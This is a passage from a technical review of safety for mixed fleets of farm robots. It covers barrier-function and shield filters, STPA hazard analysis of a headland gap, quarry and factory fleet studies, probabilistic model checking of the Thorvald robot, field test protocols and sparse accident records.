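Two filters with different settings can also conflict. Suppose both use α = 0.5 and equal shares, but A's maker sets the minimum distance at 1 m and B's maker sets it at 0.5 m. When the robots are 0.75 m apart, A's filter makes it back away at about 6 cm/s, and B's filter lets it follow at the same speed. The pair moves slowly along the headland, much like the formation robots whose sensors gave different readings. If A cannot reverse, B stops only when it is 0.5 m from A.

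Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation*, designed a filter for teams of robots with different brakes and steering. It makes sure that every robot can always still stop safely. For each robot, the program calculates a stopping manoeuvre that suits its own brakes and steering, then mixes it with the proposed action:

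action = stop + λ(proposal − stop)

Here λ is a number from 0 to 1, unrelated to the multiplier above. The program tests values of λ and picks the highest one that would still let all the robots in a group of neighbours stop safely after the next step. If they could stop safely before that step, λ = 0 always works, so the filter always has a safe action to choose.

With the new filter, no two robots came closer than the required distance in 150 simulated trials with 10 to 30 robots. With an ordinary barrier filter, at least one pair came too close in 86% of the trials with 30 robots. That figure was 28% when the new filter assumed that all robots braked in the same way. A filter that treated every neighbour as a worst-case moving obstacle did worst, with only 5.1% of robots reaching their goals safely in teams of 30.

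The robots also have to use the same λ. When each of 30 robots set its own value, in 26 of 50 trials some pairs failed the stopping test even though each robot had passed its own check. A fleet with robots from several makers would therefore need a common protocol as well as a filter in each robot.

The proof assumes that two robots can already stop safely when the filter first considers them as a pair. The simulated robots drove at up to 1 m/s, and the check began 3 m before they reached the required distance. A and B would need at least 5.70 m on wet soil. In a test of five small physical robots at up to 0.3 m/s, all reached their goals under the new filter, while two collided under the ordinary one.

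### Safe but stuck

A barrier can prevent a collision but leave the robots deadlocked. If A and B start 4 m apart and drive as fast as the simple limit allows, after ten seconds they are within 2 cm of the minimum distance and have practically stopped, so neither gets through the gap. *FORMULA* (2026) reports a similar stall with four simulated robots at a crossing. Its remedy is a program that detects the stall and shifts the robots' intermediate targets.

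Rostomyan and colleagues try to prevent the stall by adding an order of priority to the optimisation. A table of numbers, called a yielding matrix, sets which robot in each pair should give way, and the program slows that robot. They proved that the robots cannot all stop permanently before one has cleared the crossing. The proof requires that each robot's own controller would start it moving from rest and that one robot has priority over all the others.

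The order in which the robots cross is not fixed. In one simulation, the robot with priority broke down 10 m before the crossing, so the other went first. If a robot breaks down inside the crossing, the other stops at the edge and waits. The method uses a central controller that has every robot's exact position and speed.

### A filter for changing groups

Robots in a field move in and out of radio range, so a policy has to deal with a changing group. Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology*, treat the robots as points in a network, with a link between any two that are close enough to communicate. The policy weights each neighbour differently and ignores robots out of range, so it can handle groups of different sizes.

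A separate filter checks each action using a laser scanner that measures 36 distances across the 180 degrees in front of the robot. The filter predicts where the action would take the robot and checks whether a safety circle around that position would be clear. If not, it searches for the closest safe alternative, at the same speed or 20% slower and with a different rate of turn.

The researchers compared the method with three other learning methods. They ran 100 simulated trials for each of three settings of how close a robot had to come to its target. The table gives the range of results across these settings.

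| Method | Trials completed | Trials with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95–99% | 0% |
| Full method without the filter | 52–68% | 31–45% |
| MASAC | 65–78% | 8–18% |
| MATD3 | 48–72% | 18–32% |
| MADDPG | 5–12% | 75–91% |

Without the filter, the researchers' own policy collided more often than MASAC, even though its reward penalised collisions. So the filter explains the lack of collisions, while the network design helped more robots arrive. No collisions in 100 trials is a good result, but a method that collides in 3% of trials would still have about a 5% chance of recording none.

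In a separate test of team size, the success rate fell from 88% with five robots to 68% with eight. All the failures were timeouts. Robots that had arrived blocked the space around the targets, and the filter kept the others out. Four small physical robots completed an indoor course without a collision.

The guarantee covers only one step at a time and only what the scanner detects. The prediction also assumes that the robot reaches the new speed immediately. For a heavy farm machine, the filter would need to account for stopping distance and offer a full stop as an alternative.

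### Barrier functions on a simulated farm

In *Collision Avoidance for Wheeled Mobile Robots in Smart Agricultural Systems*, Amertet and Gebresenbet (2025) applied barrier functions to farm robots. Their formulation covers any number of robots and assumes that every position is available centrally. But their published results show only one simulated robot driving around one or two fixed obstacles, so the study did not test whether barrier functions keep several farm robots apart.

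The researchers report a 93% improvement over rapidly exploring random trees, a method that searches for a route by trying random points. This figure is the reduction in the remaining error of a quantity they call control gain, from 0.7 to 0.05. It does not measure collisions, and they report no collision rates. Their method's remaining position error was 0.005 m, compared with 0.02 m for the random trees and 0.4 m for adaptive model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short distance ahead. The researchers cite other papers for both baselines' results, so those results may come from different tests.

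### Shields from formal rules

Barrier functions suit distances and speeds. For rules about order or number, such as "never two robots in the gap", designers can use a shield, a filter that a program derives from a formal rule. They write the rule in temporal logic, a language with terms such as "always" and "until":

always not (A in the gap and B in the gap)

The program combines the rule with a finite-state model of the field. It starts with every state that satisfies the rule and removes any state where no action is certain to lead to another remaining state. It repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The shield then allows only actions that lead to the remaining states.

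A central shield can let either robot into the gap and keep the other out. If each robot has its own shield and neither can rely on the other, each has to stay out because the other might enter at the same moment.

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use contracts to keep a group of learning robots safe. One robot might promise to stay out of a gap until another has passed, so that the second robot's shield can let it enter. A program checks all the promises together and approves them only if they imply the global specification and every robot can keep its own promise. If every robot then meets its local specification, the group is guaranteed to meet the global one. This rules out any unintended collective behaviour that would violate the global specification.

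The researchers proved that the robots never break the rule if they start in an approved state and always obey their shields. The proof also assumes that the model is accurate and that each robot can work out its permitted actions from its own observations. If a software update removes B's promise, the guarantee for A no longer holds, even though A has not changed.

The method was tested on six simulated tasks. In three of them, separate shields could not enforce the chosen rule without contracts. In the largest tasks, the program evaluated up to 12,001 sets of promises and approved up to 390. The robots could then experiment with the approved sets to learn which earned the most reward, without breaking the rule.

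The rules in this method can only state what must never happen. They cannot require that B eventually gets through the gap, so if A breaks down there, B may wait forever without violating any rule.

How well a shield works also depends on how far each robot can see. Yang and Yoshida tested shields for robots that do not communicate. On a grid of 16 cells with nine obstacles, two robots that moved at random collided in 72.7% of runs without a shield and in no runs with one. A cautious shield kept the robots mostly still, and both reached their targets in 5% of runs. A less restrictive shield raised this to 93%. With three robots that could see one cell away, the less restrictive shield failed to find a safe action in 41% of runs. This fell to 2% when they could see two cells away.

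### Wet soil, errors, lost messages and people

None of these studies reports a test on wet soil or with lost messages. The effects on A and B can be calculated, however.

If the filter accounts for stopping distance but uses the braking figure for dry soil, it lets both robots drive at 1.38 m/s when they are 4 m apart. On wet soil they need 4.90 m to stop from that speed, so they collide. With the correct figure, the filter would limit them to 1.04 m/s. If nobody updates the figure after rain, the more detailed barrier can therefore be more dangerous than the simple one, which would have limited each robot to 0.75 m/s. A shield has a similar weakness if its model leaves out sliding. The designer can add sliding as a possible result of braking, but the shield will then forbid more actions.

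The two robots' position errors can total up to 0.1 m, so a filter set to keep them 1 m apart may let them come within 0.9 m of each other. Setting the minimum to 1.1 m keeps the actual distance at 1 m or more.

**Lost messages.** If a position report is half a second old and 0.75 m out, as in the earlier example, the filter would allow a combined speed of 1.5 m/s at a reported distance of 4 m, although the correct limit is about 1.1 m/s. A safer filter calculates the distance as if B had been approaching at top speed since its last message. If the messages stop when the robots are 4 m apart, A must then stop within two seconds. The robots therefore stop whenever the link fails, as they would if a permission expired.

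A filter cannot keep a robot away from a person it has not detected. At 5 m, neighbouring beams of a scanner like the one Xiao and colleagues used are about 45 cm apart, so the scanner can miss a leg. A flat scanner can also miss someone lying below its beams. Pickers have no shields, so a contract cannot rely on them to stay out of the gap.

Where plants hide people until the robot is close, it has to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. If a picker may appear 1 m ahead and stand still, A can drive at no more than 1.07 m/s on dry soil or 0.82 m/s on wet soil. The robot has to drive even more slowly if the picker is walking towards it.

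## How are the hazards of a whole fleet identified?

A safety limit protects only against hazards that somebody has identified. Engineers usually look for hazards by working out which parts of each machine could fail, one machine at a time, but this misses hazards that arise from interactions between machines that are working properly. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) covers these too, because it starts from the commands and feedback that pass between machines and people. Researchers have applied STPA to driverless fleets in a quarry, a factory and a laboratory, but there appears to be no published STPA of a farm fleet.

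### What a list of faults leaves out

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer lists the parts of a machine, how each can fail and the effects of each failure. In fault tree analysis, the engineer starts from an accident and works back to the failures that could cause it. *Risk Assessment Methods for Autonomous Agricultural Machines* includes FMEA among the methods commonly used for such machines.

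The closest farm examples each cover a single machine. *Proceedings of the 18th International Overture Workshop* (2021) contains a fault tree for a driverless combine harvester, in which an obscured camera or a poorly performing laser scanner can lead to a collision. In *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment*, Adam, Ye and colleagues (2025) modelled a robot, its sensors and the people near it, and calculated how much a better detector or warning system would reduce the risk.

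Separate fault trees for robot A and robot B could both be complete and still miss the deadlock at the gap, since nothing has failed when both robots wait. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, explain that studying parts separately works only if they behave the same alone as they do together. They give the example of a car rental company that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Parked cars move this way on a ferry, so the devices worked as designed and disabled the rental cars during the crossing. The cars could not drive off at the port, and the ferries were stuck there until tow trucks removed the cars.

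*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) gives the same reason for using STPA in a very different setting.

### Losses and hazards at the gap

An STPA begins with losses, which are outcomes that the people affected are not willing to accept. For the headland gap, these could be:

- L1: a person is injured or killed
- L2: a machine or the crop suffers damage
- L3: the fleet does not finish its work in time
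- L4: the picker loses working time

The reward described earlier left out the picker's waiting time. In the hazard analysis, that time counts as a loss, but only if someone consults the pickers before the analysis starts.

A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions:

- H1: two robots are closer together than the separation distance (L1, L2, L3)
- H2: a robot is too close to a person to stop in time (L1)
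- H3: one or more robots block the gap and cannot move on (L3, L4)

The list omits brake failure because it is only one possible cause of H1 and H2. Wet soil can cause the same hazards even when the brakes work. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to limit the list to about seven to ten hazards at this stage and add detail later.

Reversing each hazard gives a constraint on the whole system, such as "robots must keep the separation distance". A second constraint covers violations of the first. If two robots come too close, the system must detect this and prevent a collision.

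### Commands and feedback

The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who commands whom and what feedback comes back. The table shows a simple version for the gap.

| Source of the command | Command | Recipient | Feedback to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Start, stop, resume, close or reopen the gap | Fleet controller | Map of the robots, alarms, pictures |
| Fleet controller | Enter the gap, wait | A and B | Position, speed, report of having left the gap |
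| A and B | Drive, steer, brake | Their own wheels and brakes | Wheel speed, position, scanner readings |
| Supervisor | "Go through" or "stay back" | Picker | Whatever the supervisor sees or hears |

The last row would not appear in any technical drawing of the fleet. If the supervisor waves the picker through the gap, the fleet controller receives no message and may send B in at the same time.

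Each source of commands also needs a model of the situation. The fleet controller records whether the gap is free or occupied, and the supervisor has a mental picture of where everyone is. Feedback keeps these models up to date, and commands can be dangerous when a model no longer matches the field.

### Four ways to get one command wrong

The analyst next looks for situations in which each command would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas list four types of unsafe command and state that no other type is possible. A command can be missing when it is needed, or given when it should not be. It can come too early, too late or in the wrong order, or it can last too long or end too soon.

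In this example, "enter the gap" is a permission that stays in force until it expires or the fleet controller withdraws it. Each unsafe case leads to a constraint.

| Type | Unsafe case at the gap | Hazard | Constraint on the fleet controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given when it should not be | B receives permission while A is inside | H1 | It must not let B enter until all of A, including anything A tows, has left the gap |
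| Not given | The gap is free and both robots are waiting, but neither receives permission | H3 | It must let exactly one waiting robot enter within 10 seconds of the gap becoming free |
| Given too late | B receives permission after the picker has stepped into the gap, because the last report of an empty gap is three seconds old | H2 | It must use only reports less than half a second old, and treat the gap as occupied if a person could have reached it since |
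| Held too long | B stops for a bird, the picker enters the gap, and B then drives on under its old permission | H2 | It must let the permission expire after one second unless a new check shows that the gap is still free |

In the third case, the old report is the cause and the late permission is the unsafe command. Separating the two helps the analyst look for other causes. A fresh report could lead to the same command if, for example, a parked trailer hides the picker from the camera.

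A picker walking briskly can cover 4.5 m in three seconds. Even if the report arrived with no delay, a picker could enter the gap during the two seconds B needs to reach it from 3 m away. B therefore also has to check the gap with its own sensors just before it enters.

The analyst should list these cases even though B would normally brake for A or the picker, because STPA is a worst-case analysis. Dust might hide the obstacle, or the safeguard might fail in some other way.

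The fourth type also reveals a problem with the expiring permissions recommended earlier. If the link fails while B is halfway through the gap, the permission ends too soon, and B brakes and blocks the gap for everyone. Under a better rule, B can't enter once its permission has expired, but if it is already inside, it drives out if its sensors show that the way is clear. The fleet controller then has to reserve the gap and the space beyond it until B reports that it has left.

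### Looking for causes

In the last step, the analyst works out how each unsafe command could come about, and how a robot could fail to carry out a safe one. Take the case in which B receives permission while A is still inside. One cause could be a broken position sensor, which an FMEA would also find. Others involve no fault at all:

- A's satellite receiver is at the front, so A reports that it has left the gap while the weeder it tows is still inside.
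- A leaves the gap, meets the picker and reverses back in.
- The supervisor sees an empty gap in an old picture and marks it as free.

The first cause is especially likely in a fleet with robots from several makers. If A's maker uses the front of the machine as its position and B's maker uses the centre, both positions can be accurate to 0.05 m and still mislead the fleet controller. The makers would need to agree on what "left the gap" means.

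### Eight driverless haulers in a quarry

The most detailed fleet studies concern a gravel quarry where Volvo Construction Equipment used eight driverless haulers in a research project. A fleet control server gives the haulers their missions, and people drive the excavator and wheel loader that fill them. Engineers call such a group a system of systems, because each machine can also work independently. Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat concluded in *Can STPA be used for a System-of-Systems?* (2018) that certifying each machine as safe cannot guarantee that the group is safe, and they found STPA inadequate in some respects.

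In *A State-based Extension to STPA for Safety-Critical System-of-Systems*, the same researchers analysed a routine task in which a person takes over one hauler by remote control and later hands it back to the server. They found 15 unsafe commands in a first session. For example, if the server releases the hauler by mistake, the hauler switches to remote control even though nobody is steering it.

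Their main criticism is that STPA examines one command at a time, so it can miss a danger from a combination of commands. To look for such cases, they drew the possible states of the hauler, remote control and server as a Petri net, a diagram in which markers move from state to state, and simulated it with delayed messages.

In one simulation, the hauler was in automatic and remote mode at once, and the system deadlocked. A real hauler cannot be in both modes, but the result pointed to a sequence that could occur. An operator returns the hauler to automatic control by mistake and immediately requests remote control again, while the server's order to switch to automatic is still on its way. Each message is correct, but the server and the hauler now have conflicting information about who is in control.

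The same could happen at the gap. Suppose A stops inside and the supervisor takes control of it remotely. If the fleet controller then removes A from its list of active robots, it may cancel A's reservation and send B in. A robot under manual control should therefore keep its reservation until someone confirms that it has left the gap.

The method also took a lot of work. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA needs much less time and money than older methods. But in *Defining a Method to Perform Effective Hazard Analysis for a Directed SoS Based on STPA*, the quarry researchers describe having trouble completing either STPA or FMEA because the site was so complex. They made three changes:

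- They drew each machine as a single box and left out its internal parts.
- They described how people use the site and analysed only the signals involved in those uses.
- They added a check for signals that change at the same time.

With this shorter method, they found signs that problems can arise when two people or systems try to change the state of the same machine at once. They do not report how many hazards the method misses.

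### A factory and a laboratory

In *Applying STPA on Mixed Fleet Factory Scenarios*, Berger, Buysse and colleagues (2025) analysed three situations with different numbers of mobile robots, with and without a human operator. They looked for ways the robots could collide with each other, people or the building. They concluded that each robot needs a safe design, but the fleet controller's choice of routes and operating rules can make the whole system much safer. In a field, the fleet controller could keep all robots out of rows where people are picking, which no single robot could do.

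Bensaci, Zennir and colleagues (2023), in *Collision hazard Modeling and Analysis*, tried to make the method quantitative. Their two robots carry dangerous chemicals around a laboratory where people work. One hazard they list is both robots entering a narrow area together, and the matching constraint is that they enter one at a time, as at the gap. They found 29 unsafe commands in all.

They then built a Petri net with failure rates for the robots' parts and simulated four years of operation a million times. The first collision came after 542 hours on average, or about 23 days of continuous work.

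That figure needs careful reading, because the model treats the failure of a part as a collision. The rates show which parts matter:

| Part | Number in both robots | Failures per hour, each | Failures per hour, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication system | 2 | 0.0009 | 0.0018 |
| Wheel motor | 4 | 0.000009 | 0.000036 |
| Laser scanner | 2 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 |

The totals add up to 0.001846 failures per hour, or one every 542 hours. The published time to a collision is therefore nearly the same as the time until the first part fails, and in about 98% of cases that part is a communication system. If the robots stopped safely whenever they lost contact, most of these failures would cause delays instead of collisions.

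The figure also leaves out the hazards for which STPA is most useful, because Bensaci and colleagues included only failures of parts and ignored human error. They also say the model becomes hard to read and evaluate with more than two robots. Their result is therefore not an estimate of how often working robots would collide or how likely an injury would be.

### From quarries to farms

The steps of STPA can be applied to a farm with little change, since a field also has a fleet controller, machines that carry out its commands, and people on foot. The lists of hazards are harder to reuse because the quarry haulers follow fixed tracks inside a restricted area, while a farm may have dog walkers, a different layout every season and machines from several makers. No single maker has all the information needed to draw the full control structure.

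*A Process to Support Safety Analysis for a System-of-Systems*, a later study of the same quarry, describes a way to collect that information. The researchers describe the fleet at three levels: the whole site with its people and weather, the messages between machines, and each machine by itself. At each level, they use prompts such as "no", "more" and "late" to look for hazards. On a farm, "more" could mean an extra robot hired at harvest, and "late" could mean a delay in noticing that a visitor has entered the operating zone.

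Farms often change the routes, number and software of their machines, and the researchers warn that any of these changes may require another look at the safety arguments.

People also need to know what a machine is about to do. *Assessing an automated mining operation with STPA* recommends clearer signals of a machine's operating mode, and a better view of the site to keep people from walking up to drill rigs that are working automatically. Similarly, a picker may not know whether a robot standing still at the gap is switched off or about to move, and a light that shows which would help.

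### One supervisor, several machines

A supervisor is part of the control structure and can also give unsafe commands, such as "resume" while the picker is still in front of A. The analyst has to find out what the supervisor could see at that moment and how long they had to decide, because blaming the mistake on carelessness would end the analysis too early.

Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues (2021), in *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, did this for one person who supervises several drones. Software plans the flights, and the operator approves or rejects each plan. The researchers found 130 ways in which the arrangement could become dangerous, and drew up 65 design recommendations. Three of the examples they describe concern approvals that come too late:

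- A plan becomes urgent while it waits for approval, and nothing alerts the operator.
- The software changes the plan so often that the operator never finishes checking it.
- The situation changes between the operator's approval and the moment the drones act on it.

All three problems could occur in a field. For example, the supervisor may approve reopening the gap just before the picker walks into it. A fleet controller could reduce the risk by keeping the plan fixed while the supervisor checks it, and by checking the gap again before any robot moves. The study analysed a general model of such a system and did not test real operators, so it does not show how often these problems occur.

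There is little evidence on how many machines one person can watch. Johnson and colleagues cite research from 2007 in which one person could control four or five vehicles directly, or supervise about 12 drones that handled the details themselves. The eight orchard sprayers that one GUSS employee can monitor fall between those numbers. But the studies are old and did not involve farm machines, and a farm supervisor may have other work. Tom Coggan, for example, was driving a combine while responsible for two sprayers.

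The number of robots one person can supervise depends on how often they need help. Suppose each robot stops twice an hour and the supervisor needs three minutes to look at the pictures and release it. Eight robots take up 48 minutes of every hour, and ten take up the full hour. If better sensors halve the number of stops, the same person can handle twice as many robots.

Averages hide the worst moments, though. If a dust cloud stops all eight robots at once, the last one waits 21 minutes before the supervisor looks at it. A hurried supervisor may start pressing "resume" without checking the pictures. A farm should therefore base the number of robots on what happens on a bad day, even if the law allows more.

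### When the policies keep changing

A hazard list describes the fleet as it was at the time of the analysis. The quarry researchers call their analysis "non-persistent" because software updates change how machines behave, and the size of those changes rarely has a set limit. The problem is greater with robots that keep learning while they work, since their behaviour can change without any update.

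Part of the list stays valid after such changes. The rule that B must not enter the gap without permission remains correct whatever B learns, and a safety filter can enforce it. The assumptions behind the list are more likely to fail. Suppose B used to wait 4 m from the gap, which left A enough room to come out and turn. After further training, B waits 1 m from the gap because this saves two seconds. A can no longer get out, and the robots deadlock even though B still obeys the rule.

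The analyst can guard against this by writing down each assumption, such as "B waits at least 4 m from the gap", and having the fleet controller check it while the robots work. If B breaks the assumption, the fleet controller stops B and someone reviews that part of the analysis. This is more realistic than repeating the whole STPA after each of the 78 updates a year in the earlier example.

*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) extends the method to systems that change their behaviour while running. It provides a general model of such a system and a set of points the analyst must examine, and applies both to three systems from earlier research. Engineers carry out this analysis during design, so they can cover only the kinds of change they foresee.

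Another extension covers how a policy was trained. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) reviewed 31 papers, nearly all of which analysed only the finished system in operation. Just four dealt with groups of mobile robots. The team's method, DeepSTPA, adds the training process to the control structure, so the designer's choice of reward becomes a command that can be unsafe and test results become feedback. If a robot at the gap keeps the picker waiting, an analyst could use DeepSTPA to trace the delay to a reward that leaves out the picker's time.

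Qi and colleagues tried DeepSTPA on an automatic braking system trained by reinforcement learning. They judged that it found hazards and causes more completely than ordinary STPA, but took more time and was harder to use. They made this comparison themselves and did not count the extra hazards it found. DeepSTPA also requires details of the reward and training, which a farmer who buys a finished robot will rarely have.

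## What do models, tests and accident records show about safety?

A hazard analysis lists what can go wrong in a shared field, but a farmer also needs to know how often it will happen. Evidence on this comes from models, staged tests of dangerous situations, and records of real accidents. So far, most of it covers one machine at a time, and it gives no reliable figure for how often robots in a fleet will injure someone or collide with each other.

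### Calculating the probability of an accident

In probabilistic model checking, an engineer describes the system as a set of states, with a probability for each step from one state to the next. Software then calculates the probability of an event over every possible path through those states. A simulation covers only some of the paths, so it can miss a rare one.

Suppose the picker is standing in the gap as robot A approaches. A tries to detect them from far away, which fails 20% of the time, and again from nearby, which fails 10% of the time. If both attempts fail, A hits the picker. To find the probability of a collision, we work backwards. It is 0.1 once A is near, so it is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 when A is far away. If the picker is in the gap in one crossing out of ten, the probability is 0.002 per crossing. Over 50 crossings, the probability of at least one collision is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or 9.5%.

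A model-checking program does this for many thousands of states. For each state s, it calculates the probability x(s) of reaching the accident from there:

x(s) = max Σ p(s → s′) x(s′)

The sum covers all possible next states s′, and x is 1 for the accident and 0 once the job has ended safely. If the model leaves a choice open, such as which robot moves first, "max" selects the most dangerous option.

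The result is exact for the model, but the model may be wrong. For instance, it assumes that the two detection attempts fail independently. If dust on the lens causes every close-range failure and also blinds A at long range, both attempts fail together 10% of the time instead of 2%. The probability of a collision over 50 crossings then becomes 39.5%, even though each attempt fails as often as before.

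### Robots among fruit pickers

*Probabilistic model-checking of collaborative robots* (Guevara, Khalid and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to Thorvald II, a four-wheeled robot made by SAGA Robotics. It can carry trays for pickers, pick fruit, or treat strawberry plants with ultraviolet light to control mildew.

The study grew out of MeSAPro, a project on safe robots for soft-fruit farms that ran from 2020 to 2022. The University of Lincoln worked on it with SAGA Robotics, and one of the study's four researchers owns shares in the company. The University of York's *Medium-Sized AGV for soft-fruit Production (MeSAPro)* reports that farm workers make up 1% of the UK workforce but account for 20% of workplace deaths. According to the Lincoln Centre for Autonomous Systems, the project's safety measures were being added to the software of Thorvald robots in commercial use.

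In the model, one robot meets one person at a time. The distance between them changes in steps, from more than 7 m down to contact. At each step, the robot may fail to detect the person, and the person may fail to understand its lights and voice messages. A trained worker can also signal with a gesture, which the robot may misread. The robot has to stop if someone comes within 1.2 m, or within 7 m when its ultraviolet lamps are on. If it still hits someone, a pressure-sensitive skin should stop it.

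Guevara and colleagues chose the failure probabilities without using measured data. In their "ideal" case, detection fails 10 to 30% of the time, depending on distance, and the robot misreads 10% of gestures. In the "worst" case, detection fails 20 to 50% of the time and the robot misreads 30% of gestures. They then varied one kind of failure at a time to find out which mattered most.

The table shows the probability that a robot carrying trays has at least one collision, after which it stops, during a job of five trips to the collection point. The results are for the ideal settings and a 10% probability of an unplanned meeting at each opportunity.

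| Failure | Failure occurs 10% of the time | Failure always occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Robot misreads a worker's gesture | 14.4% | 78.9% |
| Visitor does not understand the warnings | 14.2% | 36.2% |
| Robot does not detect a worker more than 3.6 m away | 14.3% | 15.5% |
| Robot loses track of a worker's position | 14.4% | 15.4% |
| Robot detects a worker at the end of a row only within 3.6 m | 14.4% | 14.4% |

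In this model, misunderstandings matter more than late detection. A worker who signals "stop" stands close to the robot and expects it to obey, so a misread gesture can quickly lead to a collision. In the middle case, reducing misread gestures from 20% to 10% lowers the probability of a collision from about 22% to 13%. Late detection at the end of a row makes little difference because the robot also gives regular warnings whether or not it has detected anyone.

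The pressure-sensitive skin affects how bad a collision is. The probability that the robot hits a worker and keeps moving is 1.7% per job if the skin fails 10% of the time, and 15.8% if it always fails.

These figures are more useful for comparing failures than for predicting injuries. A rate of 14% means a collision in one job out of seven, and each job takes about one battery charge. No farm would keep using such a robot, so the chosen probabilities are probably too pessimistic. The model also counts every collision, however light, as an injury.

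With the ultraviolet lamps on, keeping visitors away matters more than detecting them. In the ideal case, the probability that a visitor comes too close is 17.8% if detection fails 10% of the time and 20.8% if it always fails. If every opportunity for an unplanned meeting leads to one, the probability rises to 88.7%, even when detection fails only 10% of the time. Guevara and colleagues conclude that a robot with robust detection could still harm untrained people with a probability of around 41%. That figure is for the worst case, where the other safeguards are least reliable, and it counts anyone who comes within 7 m as injured, even if they leave at once.

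The model leaves out two things that matter in a shared field. One is speed. Robot A can stop within 1.2 m on dry soil only if it is driving at 1.2 m/s or less, and on wet soil the limit is 0.91 m/s. At its top speed of 1.5 m/s, it can't stop in time if it starts braking when the picker is 1.2 m away.

The model covers only one robot. Thorvald would be likely to meet another machine when it moves sideways from one row to the next, and its sensors are placed so that it cannot detect what is in its way during that move. The largest version of the model has 172,970 states, and the program checks each type of injury in under ten seconds. Two such robots could have up to 30 billion combined states, so an engineer would have to simplify the model a great deal. A small model of only the move between rows would be manageable, and it could reveal a rare sequence of late messages that a simulation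 might never produce.

### Simulating a fleet

A simulator can handle larger fleets because it follows one run at a time. The Danish project with the Robotti field robots plans to simulate the fleet before work starts. An operator would choose the robots and set their tasks, safety requirements and levels of autonomy, and the simulation would help plan the work. During the work, the live digital model mentioned earlier would monitor the robots. A robot in an unclear situation could stop and wait for the operator's advice.

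Aarhus University presents these as the project's contributions but gives no figures for collisions, deadlocks or how closely the simulated fleet matches the real one. The plans are therefore not yet evidence that a fleet of Robottis is safe.

A simulator is good at finding rare problems that its model covers. If A and B deadlock once in 2,000 meetings, 10,000 simulated meetings will contain about five deadlocks, and the designer can replay each one. But if the designer left the weeder that A tows out of the model, B will never hit it in the simulation, however many meetings the designer runs.

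### Tests with real machines

Test protocols check whether a finished machine reacts properly in staged situations. Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues (2025), in *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture*, compare two sets of protocols. Japan's national agricultural research organisation, NARO, developed one for tractors and rice transplanters. The French research institute INRAE developed the other, called ARPA, with robot makers.

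| Test | What happens |
|---|---|
| NARO, tractors | The tractor approaches standard obstacles and has to warn people nearby and stop without touching them |
| NARO, rice transplanters | The machine drives forwards and backwards at simulated ridges and has to stay inside the paddy |
| ARPA 1 | The robot approaches a standard obstacle placed straight ahead, then to the side |
| ARPA 2 | The robot stands in a chamber with artificial fog or rain and has to detect the obstacle |
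| ARPA 3 | The robot works in an irregular field shaped like a whale, and one planned route crosses the edge |
| ARPA 4 | The robot has to stop before it touches a heated child dummy, which stands or lies in the field or between orchard rows |

NARO also tests what happens when the remote control loses its connection, and runs the machine autonomously in a field of at least 50 by 20 metres. One obstacle, roughly the shape of a seated person, represents both people and objects. The French dummy is a harder test of whether a robot can detect a small person lying down.

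Every test that Piovaccari and colleagues describe uses one machine, so a robot could pass them all and still collide with another robot or deadlock with one at the gap. Suppose A and B each detect obstacles 2 m ahead. On dry soil, each stops from full speed in 1.725 m and passes the test with a stationary obstacle. If they drive towards each other at full speed, they detect each other at 2 m but need 3.45 m to stop, so they collide.

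The fog and rain test has a similar gap. Because the robot stands still, the test covers detection but not braking on wet ground.

Testers could use the same equipment to test two robots, A and B. The robots could reach the gap with A first, B first or both together. The testers could repeat this on dry and wet soil, with messages on time, late or missing, and with or without a dummy in the gap. That makes 36 combinations, or 360 runs if they try each one ten times. Those runs would catch common problems, but a failure that occurs once in 1,000 meetings would have only about a 30% chance of appearing in them.

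### The accident record

Accident records would be the most direct evidence of safety, but few identify autonomous machines. California spent a year studying autonomous farm machines because its safety rules still require a driver on most self-propelled ones. According to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*, the state's advisory committee found almost no hard data on injuries involving autonomous tractors, in California or abroad, mainly because accident reports do not separate them from ordinary tractors.

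The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Proposed Petition Decision* had already noted that there was very little data on the safety of these machines. It concerned a request to change the rule, and the board turned down that request in 2019.

The record for tractors in general gives a rough baseline. Agri-Pulse's *Driverless tractors stoke fear mongering at Cal/OSHA* reports that, according to an engineer at Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, tractors caused 14 deaths in California from 2017 to 2022, or about 2.3 a year. Nine of the victims were crushed. Without the number of hours the tractors worked, there is no way to calculate a death rate per hour.

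The total also counts drivers and people on foot together. When a driverless tractor rolls over, nobody is in the seat to be crushed, so autonomy could prevent some deaths even if the tractor detected hazards no better than a human driver does. Removing the driver does not by itself protect people walking beside the machine, as workers do when they harvest lettuce or lay irrigation pipes.

The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Autonomous Agricultural Tractors Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) lists an analysis of past farm deaths intended to help with the design of autonomous machines. Such an analysis can identify dangerous tasks, but accidents with human drivers cannot show how two robots will react to each other.

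Injury records are even less useful for fleets. If they don't identify autonomous tractors, nobody can use them to count accidents involving two. Most deadlocks injure no one, so they don't appear in these records. One concern at the California hearing was the hypothetical case of eight tractors stopping at once for unknown reasons. An injury register would not show whether this had ever happened.

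### What 1,300 hours without an accident prove

Makers often cite the hours their machines have worked safely. The California company Monarch Tractor tested a small electric tractor under a special permit. Its chief of staff told the state board that the company had logged more than 1,300 hours by June 2022 without an accident, injury or close call (Precision Farming Dealer, 2022).

A record without accidents does not mean that the accident rate is zero. If accidents happen at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of having none in T hours is

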